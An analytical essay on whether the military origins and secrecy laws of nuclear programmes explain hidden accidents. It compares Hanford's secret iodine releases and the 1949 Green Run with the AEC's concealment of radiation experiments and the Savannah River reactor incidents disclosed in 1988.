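# Military Secrecy and Weapons Origins as an Explanation for Hidden Technological Accidents

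## The claim and how cases can test it

Nuclear technology began in weapons programmes, and in its first decades governments hid accidents, or the facts about them, from the people who lived nearby. In two of the best-known accidents, both in 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium works near Kyshtym, and a reactor that made plutonium for bombs caught fire at Windscale in Britain. In the United States, the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state began releasing radioactive iodine over nearby farmland in 1944 without telling the farmers. This secrecy occurred under elected governments in Britain and the United States as well as under the Soviet one-party dictatorship.

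All of the plants belonged to secret weapons programmes. One explanation holds that the technology's military origin, together with the secrecy law that came with it, accounts for the concealment better than the form of government or the owner of the plant. Concealment means withholding knowledge of a hazard or accident from people who are exposed to it or who could act on it. In its strongest form, the explanation predicts that the public will learn equally little about the same plant under the same secrecy law, whether the country is a democracy or a dictatorship and whether the owner is a ministry or a company. It also predicts that the facts will come out much sooner if the plant has no weapons connection.

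The claim has two main rivals, regime type and ownership. The regime explanation is that authoritarian governments hide accidents because no free press, independent court or opposition party can make them do otherwise. If so, they should hide a train crash as readily as a reactor fire. The ownership explanation is that a state that owns a plant has to police itself, and the same officials may answer for output, safety and what the newspapers print. Ownership is easy to misread when private companies run a state-owned plant, as Du Pont and later General Electric did at Hanford for the American government.

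| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons lineage | Long concealment at weapons plants under any government, and earlier disclosure at civil ones | A purely civil plant whose operator hid an accident for years |
| Regime type | Concealment of all kinds of disaster in dictatorships, and little of it in democracies | A democracy that hid as much as a dictatorship, for as long |
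| Ownership | Concealment wherever the state owns the plant | A private owner that hid accidents from its regulator |

The historian Serhii Plokhy applies the weapons explanation most broadly in *Atoms and Ashes*, a book on six nuclear disasters. Three of the six, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened at civil power stations, but Undark's review of the book, *A Timely History of Nuclear Catastrophes* (2022), notes that even these had military origins going back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb. Another reviewer, Philip Thomas, reports that Plokhy argues nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are two parts of a single industry. An explanation this broad is of little use for comparing cases, because if every power reactor has a weapons ancestor, ancestry cannot explain why news of one accident took hours to come out and news of another took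 decades. The comparison has to distinguish degrees of ancestry: a plant that made bomb material itself, a civil plant whose designers adapted a weapons reactor, and a civil plant with only a remote military forebear. Prospect's *The risk of nuclear disaster grows every day* offers a reading of the same book that doesn't depend on weapons, identifying mismanagement as the common factor across countries with very different politics.

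### Two claims in one

People who blame nuclear accidents on weapons origins often conflate two claims. The design claim is that weapons origins made the machines hazardous, because engineers built them in a hurry to make plutonium and accepted risks that a civil customer might have refused. The information claim is that classification, the legal marking of information as secret for national security, hid the hazard.

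The design claim and the information claim can each be true without the other. Atmospheric bomb tests used a highly dangerous military technology, yet in many cases the American government told the public that a hazardous test was about to take place. A government can also classify the faults of a machine that has no origins in weapons. The two claims need different evidence. Testing the design claim requires engineering history that shows who chose the layout, for what purpose, and which alternatives they rejected. For the information claim, the evidence is in documents, especially those that show whether a secrecy rule kept a given person from learning a given fact.

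Secrecy can also help cause the accident that it later hides. According to a review of Plokhy's work on Chernobyl at H-Soz-Kult, a historians' review service, Soviet authorities kept the lessons of accidents at other nuclear stations from the industry's own professionals, and this secrecy, along with breaches of safety rules, proved fatal. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of the American secrecy system, relates an allegation that wartime limits on who could know what almost led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

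### How a plutonium plant makes a hazard and a secret together

A production reactor is built to make plutonium or tritium for weapons. Its fuel is uranium, mostly uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The rarer uranium-235 splits and releases neutrons. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs these neutrons and turns by stages into plutonium-239. Workers then remove the fuel and dissolve it in acid at a separate chemical plant, where they extract the plutonium.

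Splitting uranium also leaves a mixture of radioactive fragments, including iodine-131. Most of the iodine stays inside the fuel while the fuel is intact. When the fuel is dissolved, the iodine bubbles out of the solution as a gas and goes up the stack, while most of the other fragments remain in the liquid, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a panel that in the 1990s investigated secret American radiation releases and experiments. A reactor fire can also release the iodine, as happened at Windscale. The iodine settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and people, especially children, take it in with the milk. It then collects in the thyroid gland.

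The remedy is to let the fuel cool before dissolving it. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about a thousandth of it remains after eighty. By 1949 Hanford commonly waited 90 to 100 days. A government in a hurry for plutonium has a reason to wait less. This is some of the best support for the design claim, although the danger here comes from how people ran the plant as much as from how they built it.

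The same chemistry explains why pollution figures could be military secrets. A country's plutonium output limits how many plutonium bombs it can build, and a plant tends to release more radioactivity as it handles more fuel, so someone with good measurements of the pollution could estimate the output. The United States was trying to estimate Soviet output this way, and the Green Run, a deliberate release of iodine at Hanford in December 1949, was partly a rehearsal. In 1954 officials at Hanford discussed whether to publish data on contamination of the Columbia River, where parts of the fishery might have to close. Some worried about public reaction, and there was also concern that the data would reveal the plant's plutonium output. ACHRE found that for this mixture of reasons Hanford issued no figures and no public warning about the fish until many years later.

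The information claim is hard to test here because a real military reason and an ordinary wish to avoid bad publicity both favored secrecy. The outcome alone cannot show which of them led to it.

### Classification and Restricted Data

Most American secrets are created under an executive order, which lets an authorised official mark a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much the official judges its disclosure would damage national security. Compartmentalisation further limits each person inside the system to the secrets their job requires. Quist traces this rule to the civilian scientists who ran American defence research in 1940 and wanted to convince the military that academics could keep secrets, though critics usually blame the army for it.

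Nuclear information follows different secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act kept. The current definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has since released or moved to another category. Specialists call this information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. It also need not belong to the government. According to Quist, a private person can originate Restricted Data, though today only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing.

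The category once covered nearly all nuclear information, including information on civilian power. Under the current, narrower rules, information on civilian power reactors is presumed open, except for uranium enrichment technology, and critical details of producing nuclear material are presumed secret.

ACHRE distinguished between keeping secret the fact that someone is running a risk, the purpose behind it, and the means. In the bomb tests, the design of the bomb and many of the tests' specific purposes were secret, but the fact of a hazardous test was often public. People downwind who know only that fact can still stay indoors, change what they eat, or leave. A government with a sound reason to hide purpose and means may therefore still be able to warn people, and a case in which it hid even the fact of the risk needs a further explanation. This reasoning is weaker for the river data,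 because a precise statement of the hazard might itself have given away the military secret.

US federal regulations (10 CFR 1045.75) now bar officials from classifying nuclear information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". They also bar officials from classifying facts "bearing solely on" the environment or on the health and safety of workers and the public.

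The ban covers only information that bears "solely" on health, so it would not obviously have freed the Columbia River data, which revealed both a health hazard and a production rate. Other parts of the same rules would help, since they presume that the types of waste from weapons production are unclassified, along with total production rates that do not reveal anything about the weapons stockpile. Enforcement depends mostly on insiders. The rules encourage anyone with access to a secret to challenge its classification and forbid retribution for doing so. Outsiders may also ask for declassification, but they must describe the information they want, which is hard to do if they don't know the hazard exists.

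The ban is also recent. An earlier version appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* (2014), among rules that date from December 1997, so it did not bind the officials who kept Hanford's secrets in the 1940s and 1950s. It may not be permanent either. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure published in May 2026, set all of part 1045 to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department renews it. The measure was to lapse if it drew serious objections, but the official text of part 1045, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, records a change by that July date, which suggests that the expiry clause took effect. The ban was still in force in August.

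### Secrecy as a cause in its own right

The best-known official statement of the idea that secrecy itself does damage came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. Its summary, reprinted as *Secrecy* (2013), treats secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent the public cannot know, and warns that too much of it leaves even policymakers badly informed. Moynihan put the most emphasis on the harm to policymakers in his *Chairman's Foreword*. He argued that the Soviet Union decayed partly because the responsible people "rarely really knew what was going on", and he cited the Soviet leaders who thought they could keep the Chernobyl explosion secret from the world.

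Moynihan drew on the sociologists Edward Shils and Max Weber. Shils defined secrecy in 1956 as compulsory withholding backed by the threat of punishment. Weber had argued decades earlier that bureaucracies normally conduct their business in secret. His argument offers doubtful support for the weapons explanation, however. If every bureaucracy keeps secrets, then a railway ministry or a power company will too, and weapons law only gives officials a strong legal means of doing what they would do anyway.

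In the chapter *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist describes how the British navy chose a gun-control system for its warships in 1912 and 1913 under such secrecy that it picked the inferior one, a choice that hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland. This is only one episode, but it suggests that military secrecy can produce bad engineering even under an elected government and without nuclear technology.

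### What to record for each case

Comparing cases fairly means asking, for each one, what the authorities or the company hid, from whom, for how long, and under what legal power.

The first answer should distinguish fact, purpose and means. The second matters because "the public" is often too vague a description of who was uninformed. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) covered a 1989 Senate committee report on workers at American weapons plants. More than 600,000 people had worked at the plants over 45 years, and the committee's chairman, Senator John Glenn, said that the programme exposed large numbers of them to potential danger and "did nothing to warn them". Operators of similar plants, regulators and senior politicians can also be uninformed.

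The measure for the third is disclosure delay, the time between an event and the first official public account of what was hidden. For the Green Run, the delay was about 36 years. A government may announce an accident the same day but hide its causes for decades, so each hidden matter needs its own measurement.

The fourth answer will sometimes be "none". In its chapter on secrecy, ACHRE found that in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, decided to keep wartime radiation experiments secret out of concern for public opinion and lawsuits, even where it did not expressly invoke national security. Around 1950, officials told researchers that certain information was unclassified but that they should still keep it from the press. If many cases are like this, the information claim is doubtful as a claim about law, though a looser version about the habits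 of weapons agencies could still be true.

### What a few cases can and cannot settle

One private company in a democracy that hid a civil accident for years is enough to show that weapons origins are not necessary for concealment, and one weapons plant that promptly reported a serious accident would show that they are not sufficient. It is much harder to show from a handful of cases that weapons origins matter *more* than regime or ownership, and some combinations of these factors do not exist. The Soviet state, for example, owned all of its heavy industry, so no Soviet accident can separate the effect of dictatorship from that of state ownership.

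The choice of cases also introduces bias. Historians write about these accidents largely because somebody hid something, so we can't tell from them how often operators of comparable plants disclosed accidents.

Some accidents are still unknown to outsiders. The Green Run came to light in 1986, and by 1993 congressional investigators had found twelve more secret releases. ACHRE reports that further searches by the Defense and Energy Departments raised the count to several hundred. These releases were deliberate, and many were small, but accidents can be undercounted in the same way. The known cases come disproportionately from countries that have opened their files, which can make an open country look worse than a closed one.

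The greatest difficulty is that the explanations affect one another. Governments decide how much to classify, so part of any effect of regime type will look like an effect of secrecy law. Influence can also run the other way. Harper's *Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009) recalls how a national security bureaucracy strangled Germany's young democratic institutions around the First World War. Secrecy policy can also change while a site's weapons origins, such as Hanford's, stay the same. According to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Energy Department declassified far more after Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an openness initiative in 1993 than it had in the previous five decades combined, and much of the opposition to reducing secrecy came from Congress.

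## Hanford's secret radioactive releases

The federal government owned Hanford, but private companies ran it day to day. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who directed the Manhattan Project, chose the site in 1942 for its plentiful river water and distance from large towns. Du Pont operated the plant during the war, and General Electric took over in 1946. At the start of 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replaced the army as General Electric's client.

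The contractors had some authority over safety. According to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, General Electric's radiation-safety division could decide from day to day when the plant was allowed to process reactor fuel. But federal officials decided what anyone could say about it in public.

### The routine releases of 1944 to 1947

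Most of Hanford's iodine releases came from ordinary production before its best-known release, the Green Run of December 1949. The first reactor started in September 1944 and two more followed in 1945. In the rush to make plutonium, the chemical plants dissolved fuel without the filters and long cooling times of later years. ACHRE puts the total for 1944 to 1947 at nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131. (A curie is an older unit of radioactivity, equal to 37 billion decays a second.) According to GAO, more than 45,000 curies went up the stacks each month in 1945. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* gives 739,000 curies for 1944 to 1972, so more than nine-tenths of the iodine escaped in the first four years.

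These early releases also gave the public its largest radiation doses, according to *Source Term Subcommittee*, a report from the Technical Steering Panel, which supervised the later reconstruction of those doses. Radioactivity in the Columbia River peaked in the mid-1960s, when eight reactors were discharging cooling water into it, but even then the river contributed much less to people's doses than the early iodine had.

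Hanford's radiation specialists recognised in the plant's first years that iodine was the most pressing hazard, but they did not yet know that people would get most of their dose from milk. The plant was concealing a danger its own experts only partly understood. Even a candid warning in 1945 would probably have left out the most useful advice, which was to stop giving local milk to children.

### The Green Run

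In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower assigned the Air Force to detect Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, the Air Force also wanted to find the plants that made the plutonium and estimate how much they produced. Its crews had already practised tracking gases from American plants. On twenty flights at Oak Ridge they detected gases as far as 15 miles away. On three flights at Hanford they lost the trail within two miles, because the plant's emissions had fallen too low for useful practice. On 25 October 1949 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to increase Hanford's emissions for one night.

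The operators increased the iodine release in two ways. First, they dissolved "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100 and gave the Green Run its name. Fuel cooled for 16 days holds about 600 times as much iodine-131 as the same fuel cooled for 90. Second, they left off the scrubbers, which normally caught an estimated 90 percent of the iodine in the exhaust gas. GAO says the short cooling was meant to imitate Soviet practice, which the planners presumed to be less careful.

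About two tons of fuel went into the dissolver, and the uranium began to dissolve on the evening of 2 December. The planners had forecast a release of about 4,000 curies of iodine, but the official report recorded about 7,800. John Healy, the engineer who planned the run for Hanford, said in an interview for the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Studies* (1995) that he had expected 20-day fuel and didn't know at the time that the dissolver held 16-day fuel. Four days less decay would raise the iodine by about 40 percent, which explains only part of the difference.

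The recorded figure is uncertain. The equipment for collecting iodine from the stack failed, and Healy's team had to work from moisture that had condensed in a sagging pipe. Maurice Robkin, who chaired the Technical Steering Panel's subcommittee on releases, later used the team's measurements of xenon, another gas that came off the fuel, to recalculate the iodine release as 11,000 curies. A document found later lowered the best estimate to about 9,000 curies, with a plausible range of 3,600 to 14,400.

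The weather made things worse. The plan required a steady, moderate wind, no rain, and a temperature inversion to hold the gases above the ground. Healy postponed the run for several nights, then accepted a reasonable forecast and telephoned the order to start. At about 2 a.m. the wind died, then reversed and began carrying the iodine towards the towns of Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Healy tried to get the Air Force lieutenant in charge of the aircraft out of bed to go and look, but the lieutenant preferred to wait until morning.

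Accounts still conflict over who made the final decision that the weather was good enough for the military experiment. Healy, an employee of a private contractor, said that he did and that the Air Force put no pressure on him, though he warned that his memory was fallible after more than 40 years. Another contractor official told GAO that the AEC had not wanted to go ahead and that the Air Force overruled it.

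Afterwards, radioactivity on vegetation reached 400 times the level that Hanford then considered safe for permanent livestock grazing, and the thyroids of some animals held about 80 times the permitted limit, according to ACHRE. Iodine on plants in Richland, Walla Walla and Pendleton exceeded the level at which, under 1990 federal guidance, authorities would consider keeping food off the market. Workers at the plant knew about the contamination because iodine on their shoes set off the counters, but nobody warned the people in the towns, who had no counters.

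The Green Run released only about as much iodine as Hanford did in five average days in 1945. ACHRE estimated that it would cause 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 exposed people, so it most likely caused none. For the routine releases of 1945 to 1947, the committee expected about 1.6 cases of thyroid cancer among 3,200 people. The National Park Service tells visitors that the Green Run gave many local people long-term health problems, but ACHRE's figures don't support this. If Hanford's iodine made people ill, the routine releases are a much more likely cause than the Green Run.

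The Green Run's intelligence value is also doubtful. An aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but ACHRE found no mention of the release in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on methods of detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead.

### How the secrecy worked

During the war, Du Pont, the plant's private operator, proposed a practice evacuation to prepare for an emergency. Groves, acting for the government that owned the plant, refused, saying it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". This case counts against the expectation that companies are more secretive than governments.

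In 1946 Hanford set out to measure how much iodine local farm animals were absorbing. The biologist Karl Herde recalled years later that two security agents drove him round farms along the Yakima River, introducing him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. His cover story was that he was testing an instrument that measured an animal's "health and vigor". He held the probe over each animal's thyroid and read the high numbers when the farmer was not looking. Hanford was studying the hazard seriously, but the farmers did not learn the results.

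Secrecy also restricted the staff. When Du Pont recruited Healy in 1943, a manager told him not to discuss the work even with his wife. Healy co-wrote the official report on the Green Run in 1950. When interviewed in 1994, he had not seen it since, and he told his interviewers that they knew more about it than he did.

The radioactivity in the river came from minerals in the cooling water, which became radioactive as they passed through the reactors. Healy remembered that the discharge was about a hundred times more radioactive than the engineers had calculated, because a film on the reactor tubes trapped the minerals and exposed them to radiation for longer. Fish absorbed one product, phosphorus-32, especially readily because the region's water contains little ordinary phosphorus. Hanford's scientists began measuring this absorption during the war. Hanford withheld these measurements from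 anglers in 1954, when its manager, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the river might have to close to fishing.

### Security, embarrassment and lawsuits

The clearest evidence that officials used secrecy for reasons other than security is the AEC's 1947 decision to hide the wartime radiation experiments. Colonel O. G. Haywood set out the policy in a 17 April memo to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification for the commission. He told Fidler to have documents on such work classified as secret, citing public opinion and lawsuits.

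The memo did not mention Hanford's stacks, and its rule, which officials had made to avoid lawsuits, strictly covered only experiments. But officials soon extended the rule to accidents, at least for a time. By May, according to a note in ACHRE's report, the declassification staff were counting both routine checks on plant workers and accidents in which plutonium had entered someone's body as human experiments. Another officer, Colonel Cooney, said that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret.

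The experiments included injecting plutonium into hospital patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project's army organisation, recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients because it revealed only what the rules already allowed. The AEC refused. One of its declassification officers feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the resulting publicity. Later in 1947 the heads of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory also judged that releasing such reports would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still withheld them. ACHRE could be fairly confident about the motive in this case, because people qualified to judge had already found no security reason to withhold the reports.

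The Hanford decisions are harder to sort.

| Decision | Security reason | Public-relations or legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groves refuses a practice evacuation, during the war | It would expose the project | None known |
| Security agents disguise the cattle survey, 1946 | Some of the other radioactive substances might have military significance | News of iodine across the region would cause a public outcry |
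| The AEC withholds the plutonium-injection reports, 1947 | None known | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| The Air Force and the AEC hide the Green Run, 1949 | The Soviet Union could learn to evade detection | None known |
| Hanford withholds figures on river fish, 1954 | They might reveal how much plutonium the plant made | Closing the fishery would alarm the public |

The division between the columns is not firm. ACHRE cautions that some officials may have believed that hostile public opinion itself endangered national security. An official responsible for the country's plutonium supply could reasonably think that a lawsuit or a closed fishery might interrupt it. Similar reasoning appears in a 1949 briefing paper for President Truman on radiological weapons tests in Utah, which called the risk negligible but warned that the public might react badly if it learned of the tests too early.

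ACHRE found that early Cold War classification guidelines encouraged this secrecy by instructing officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as the nation's security. In September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, proposed marking as confidential every document that described a known public health hazard. A 1951 presidential order limited classification to national security, but officials reportedly still cited public relations in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

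Motives like these fit Weber's view that bureaucracies keep secrets as a matter of course, so they give the weapons explanation only partial support.

### A cleaner plant behind the same secrecy

Hanford reduced its radioactive emissions without pressure from newspapers, courts or voters, who did not know there was a problem, so secrecy did not simply allow the hazard to continue. In 1947 an advisory panel told the AEC that the wartime level of risk was no longer appropriate. In mid-1948 the commission set up a working group on stack gases, whose chair wanted to remove as much radioactive material as was humanly and economically possible. The plant let its fuel cool for longer, timed its releases to suit the weather, and fitted scrubbers and filters. By 1949 its daily iodine emissions had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak.

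The improvement also counts against the design claim, at least for iodine. Hanford was still a weapons plant with the same kind of reactor, yet waiting longer and adding some equipment removed nearly all of the iodine. Most of the danger in 1945 therefore came from wartime haste and limited knowledge.

But the people who had installed these controls turned them off in December 1949. ACHRE's *An Analysis of the Green Run* (1994), a preliminary staff memorandum, reports no sign that anyone in government except the plan's promoters reviewed it. Parker objected only afterwards, in a monthly report that called the risk negligible but added that the radiation-safety staff would resist a repeat. Healy believed that Parker would have fought the plan if he had known about the milk. An outside reviewer in 1949 might not have known about the milk either, but nobody consulted one.

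ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run was a legitimate secret, because the Soviets could have hidden their plants better if they had known how the Americans were looking for them. The committee said it was not equipped to judge whether the planners could have warned residents without revealing that purpose. The case for keeping the routine releases secret weakened with time. Before August 1945, almost any warning might have exposed the bomb project. By the 1950s, scientists were coming to understand how milk exposed people to the releases, and officials could have told families that their children had been exposed without publishing production figures. Although this would have been too late to prevent the dose, doctors could still have checked the children's thyroids.

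### How the documents came out

In February 1986 the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for using the Freedom of Information Act, passed twenty years earlier, which gives anyone the right to request government records. ACHRE says that the department was responding to activists, and the Los Angeles Times in *The Nation* (1988) credits an environmental group in Spokane. The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* describes the Spokane newspaper's own use of the law, and says that the newspaper's lawyers later had to go to court for some of the most sensitive papers. Probably all of them contributed. The release cannot have been caused by alarm over the Chernobyl accident, which happened that April and soon raised concern about Hanford's own N Reactor.

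The department did not announce the Green Run. Reporters and residents found the name in two old periodic reports by the plant's radiation-safety staff, which were among the documents. The reporter Karen Dorn Steele described the search in an interview with the Nuclear Museum (2019). After more requests and appeals, the government declassified most of the 1950 report in 1989. The Air Force still kept several passages secret, which added to suspicions that the release had been a test of a radiation weapon or of radiation's effects on people. GAO's investigators had clearance to read those passages and found nothing in them to support those suspicions.

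The first routine releases had stayed hidden for about 41 years by 1986, five years longer than the Green Run. Elections did not bring them to light sooner, because voters cannot punish officials for something they have never heard of. Democracy made a difference later, through a disclosure law, a local press with lawyers, and a Congress that could send investigators. People who lived near the Soviet plutonium works had none of these. It probably also helped that production figures from the 1940s were of little use to an enemy by 1986, so the department gave up less by releasing them than it would have in 1950.

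Late disclosure did not restore trust. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's conclusion, based on its review of both the experiments and the releases, that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the government's later failures to be honest. Tom Bailie, who grew up on a farm near the plant and still lived there, showed the committee a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid disease, handicapped children or cancer. Federally funded scientists were then studying thyroid disease among people exposed as children, but the committee doubted that Bailie would believe the results, however good the study was.

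The committee answered "a qualified yes" when asked whether something like the Green Run could happen again. Environmental laws now cover secret programmes, but officials can invoke national security to limit or avoid the public review on which those laws depend.

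## Savannah River, naval reactors and licensed power stations compared

Hanford's work was secret, and the agency that wanted the plutonium also decided whether the plant was safe, so Hanford alone can't show whether secrecy or the lack of independent oversight did more to keep people uninformed. Other American reactors ran under different combinations of secrecy and oversight. At the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, weapons reactors operated in secret with no outside regulator. The Navy's reactors were also secret, but one office inspected them closely and demanded constant reports of trouble. Civil power stations worked mostly in the open and needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975. The AEC's weapons plants went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

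Regime type can't explain differences among these reactors, because the United States government ran or licensed all of them. Distant military origins can't explain them either, because most of the civil reactors share those origins. The office that built the submarine reactors also ran Shippingport, an early civil power station in Pennsylvania, and most American power reactors are of the same pressurised-water type.

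### The list of 30 incidents

Alvarez (2022), a campaigner who later became a Senate investigator, writes in the memoir *Savannah River* that the AEC forced 6,000 people from their homes in 1950 to clear the Savannah River site. Du Pont built and ran five reactors there to make plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear warheads. Tritium has a half-life of only 12.3 years, so the stockpile had to be replenished constantly. By 1988 the plant's last three working reactors were the country's only source of tritium.

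In 1985 a Du Pont supervisor, G. C. Ridgely, sent his superiors a list of the 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" since 1957. AIP's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear*, an article from November 1988, describes some of them. In 1960 operators restarting a reactor let its power rise more than 12 times faster than the safe rate. In 1970 two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Ridgely blamed many of the incidents on "gross procedural violations". Another Du Pont engineer, Frederick Christensen, wrote in a memo on retiring in 1981 that "one trained man stood between us and disaster" in 1965. A foreman had tried to stop a coolant leak by shutting off the reactor's water, which might have caused a steam explosion, and a senior supervisor had prevented it.

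The list reached Congress through a leak. Alvarez was preparing a hearing on a failed reactor restart when someone slipped him a copy after an interview with the Energy Department's safety experts. Senator John Glenn's committee and a House subcommittee made it public the next day, 30 September 1988. The oldest incident had stayed hidden for 31 years and the melting of fuel for 18.

That Friday, the department said it had been unaware of the accidents until its inspectors began investigating a power surge in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*. By the following Tuesday it had reversed itself, and C. Anson Franklin, an assistant secretary, acknowledged that Du Pont had notified both the department and the AEC of the incidents, the Los Angeles Times reported. A week later Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, called the criticism of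 his company "a bum rap" and said it had dutifully told the government's regional offices.

*No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (Remick, 1988) is the fullest defence. Forrest Remick was vice chairman of the plant's Reactor Safety Advisory Committee, and so had a stake in the argument. He wrote that the plant had kept a formal system for reporting reactor incidents since 1967, and that the department received daily and monthly operations reports and half-yearly incident reports. He said the list existed because his committee had asked the plant's staff to learn formally from past mistakes, and that it was not a whistle-blower's secret. The staff presented it to the committee in 1986 and later gave the information to a panel of the National Academy of Sciences. Some officials in Washington had not heard of it, but several of them were new to their jobs.

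A catalogue record independently supports part of this account. It lists the reactors' operating history among the topics of briefings to the National Academy of Sciences panel in October 1986, although the catalogued report is a "deleted version". Remick's defence is good evidence that Du Pont told the government about the incidents, but not that anyone told the public. AIP reports that department officials admitted they had, like their predecessors, withheld reports of serious accidents from the public.

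Remick also pointed out that none of the 30 incidents had injured anyone with radiation, on or off the site. Nor were they comparable to Hanford's secret radioactive releases, which neighbours had breathed in and eaten. The people who most needed to know about the 30 incidents were those who could have prevented another, including inspectors, senior officials and the members of Congress who paid for repairs.

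### Where the information stopped

The restart that led to the hearing shows most clearly how people passed on information at Savannah River, because GAO reconstructed it almost hour by hour. Peach (1988) presented GAO's findings in the testimony *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River*.

The P reactor had stood idle for four months with most of a batch of tritium still inside. About 2 percent of that tritium had decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. Nobody allowed for this when calculating the settings for the restart on 7 August, and the calculation contained other errors. The operators had to withdraw the control rods much further than predicted to get a self-sustaining chain reaction. The discrepancy was about one and a half times the largest previously recorded at the plant, and almost three times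 the size that would require a commercial reactor to shut down if nobody could explain it. If the unknown cause had suddenly disappeared, the power could have risen too fast for anyone to prevent serious damage. The operators noticed the discrepancy but kept raising the power. Two days later, so much xenon, another neutron absorber, had built up that the reactor could no longer maintain power, and they shut it down.

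The control-room supervisor mentioned the missed prediction in a routine call that first evening to a Du Pont superintendent, who didn't think it was a safety issue. The department's local office found out on 9 August, when its staff read the reactor's logbooks after the shutdown. It accepted Du Pont's explanation and approved another restart the same day, although the head of its safety branch later said his group lacked the expertise to check the analysis. On 15 August the office learned that the discrepancy was twice as large as it had thought. It had not invited the department's own safety representatives at the plant to the meeting where Du Pont explained the problem. The chairman of the department's advisory committee on nuclear safety heard about the trouble from a newspaper reporter.

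The "power surge" reported in the newspapers was a small rise in power on 10 August, after the second restart. Remick put it at 2 percent and compared it to a car's cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles an hour. GAO agreed that neither event had endangered anyone, but was concerned that the staff had carried on without understanding what the reactor was doing. When the department's investigators interviewed them, the staff indicated that they would do the same again.

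Peach blames none of these failures on classification. The people involved worked inside the secrecy system and still didn't tell one another what they needed to know. The department told Du Pont on 9 August that the company's threshold for reporting unusual events was too high, but neither of them then defined a lower one.

In one later case, the information does seem to have stayed inside the company. In October 1987 technicians removed a section of pipe from the L reactor. A Du Pont memo dated 19 April 1988 described a crack in the pipe and "significant numbers" of similar cracks in the reactors' large cooling pipes. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates* reports that the department heard about the cracked pipe in mid-December. A company spokesman called the memo an "informal communication" but accepted that it raised a reporting issue. Unnamed officials suspected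 that Du Pont had decided to leave the plant because it foresaw a scandal. Their suspicion deserves less weight than the memo, since their department had just retracted its own denial and had reason to blame its contractor.

| Matter | What Du Pont knew | When the department knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor incidents, 1957–85 | Its staff knew of them and ranked the 30 worst in 1985 | Its offices received reports over the years, but senior officials said in 1988 that they hadn't known | Congress released the list in September 1988 |
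| Failed restart, August 1988 | A superintendent knew the same evening | The local office knew after two days | Newspapers reported it that month |
| Cracked pipe from the L reactor | A researcher described the crack in April 1988 | December 1988 | Newspapers reported it in December 1988 |

Information about the 30 incidents most likely stopped within the government agency, somewhere between its offices in South Carolina and its leadership in Washington. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the AEC, didn't recall hearing about many of them. Robert Seamans, who had headed the agency that briefly ran the weapons plants after the AEC, guessed that local managers may have wanted to avoid being blamed, alarming the neighbours, or raising doubts about whether the plant could make enough plutonium and tritium. He thought the habit of military secrecy mattered as well, but most of his reasons would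 apply to a manager in any industry.

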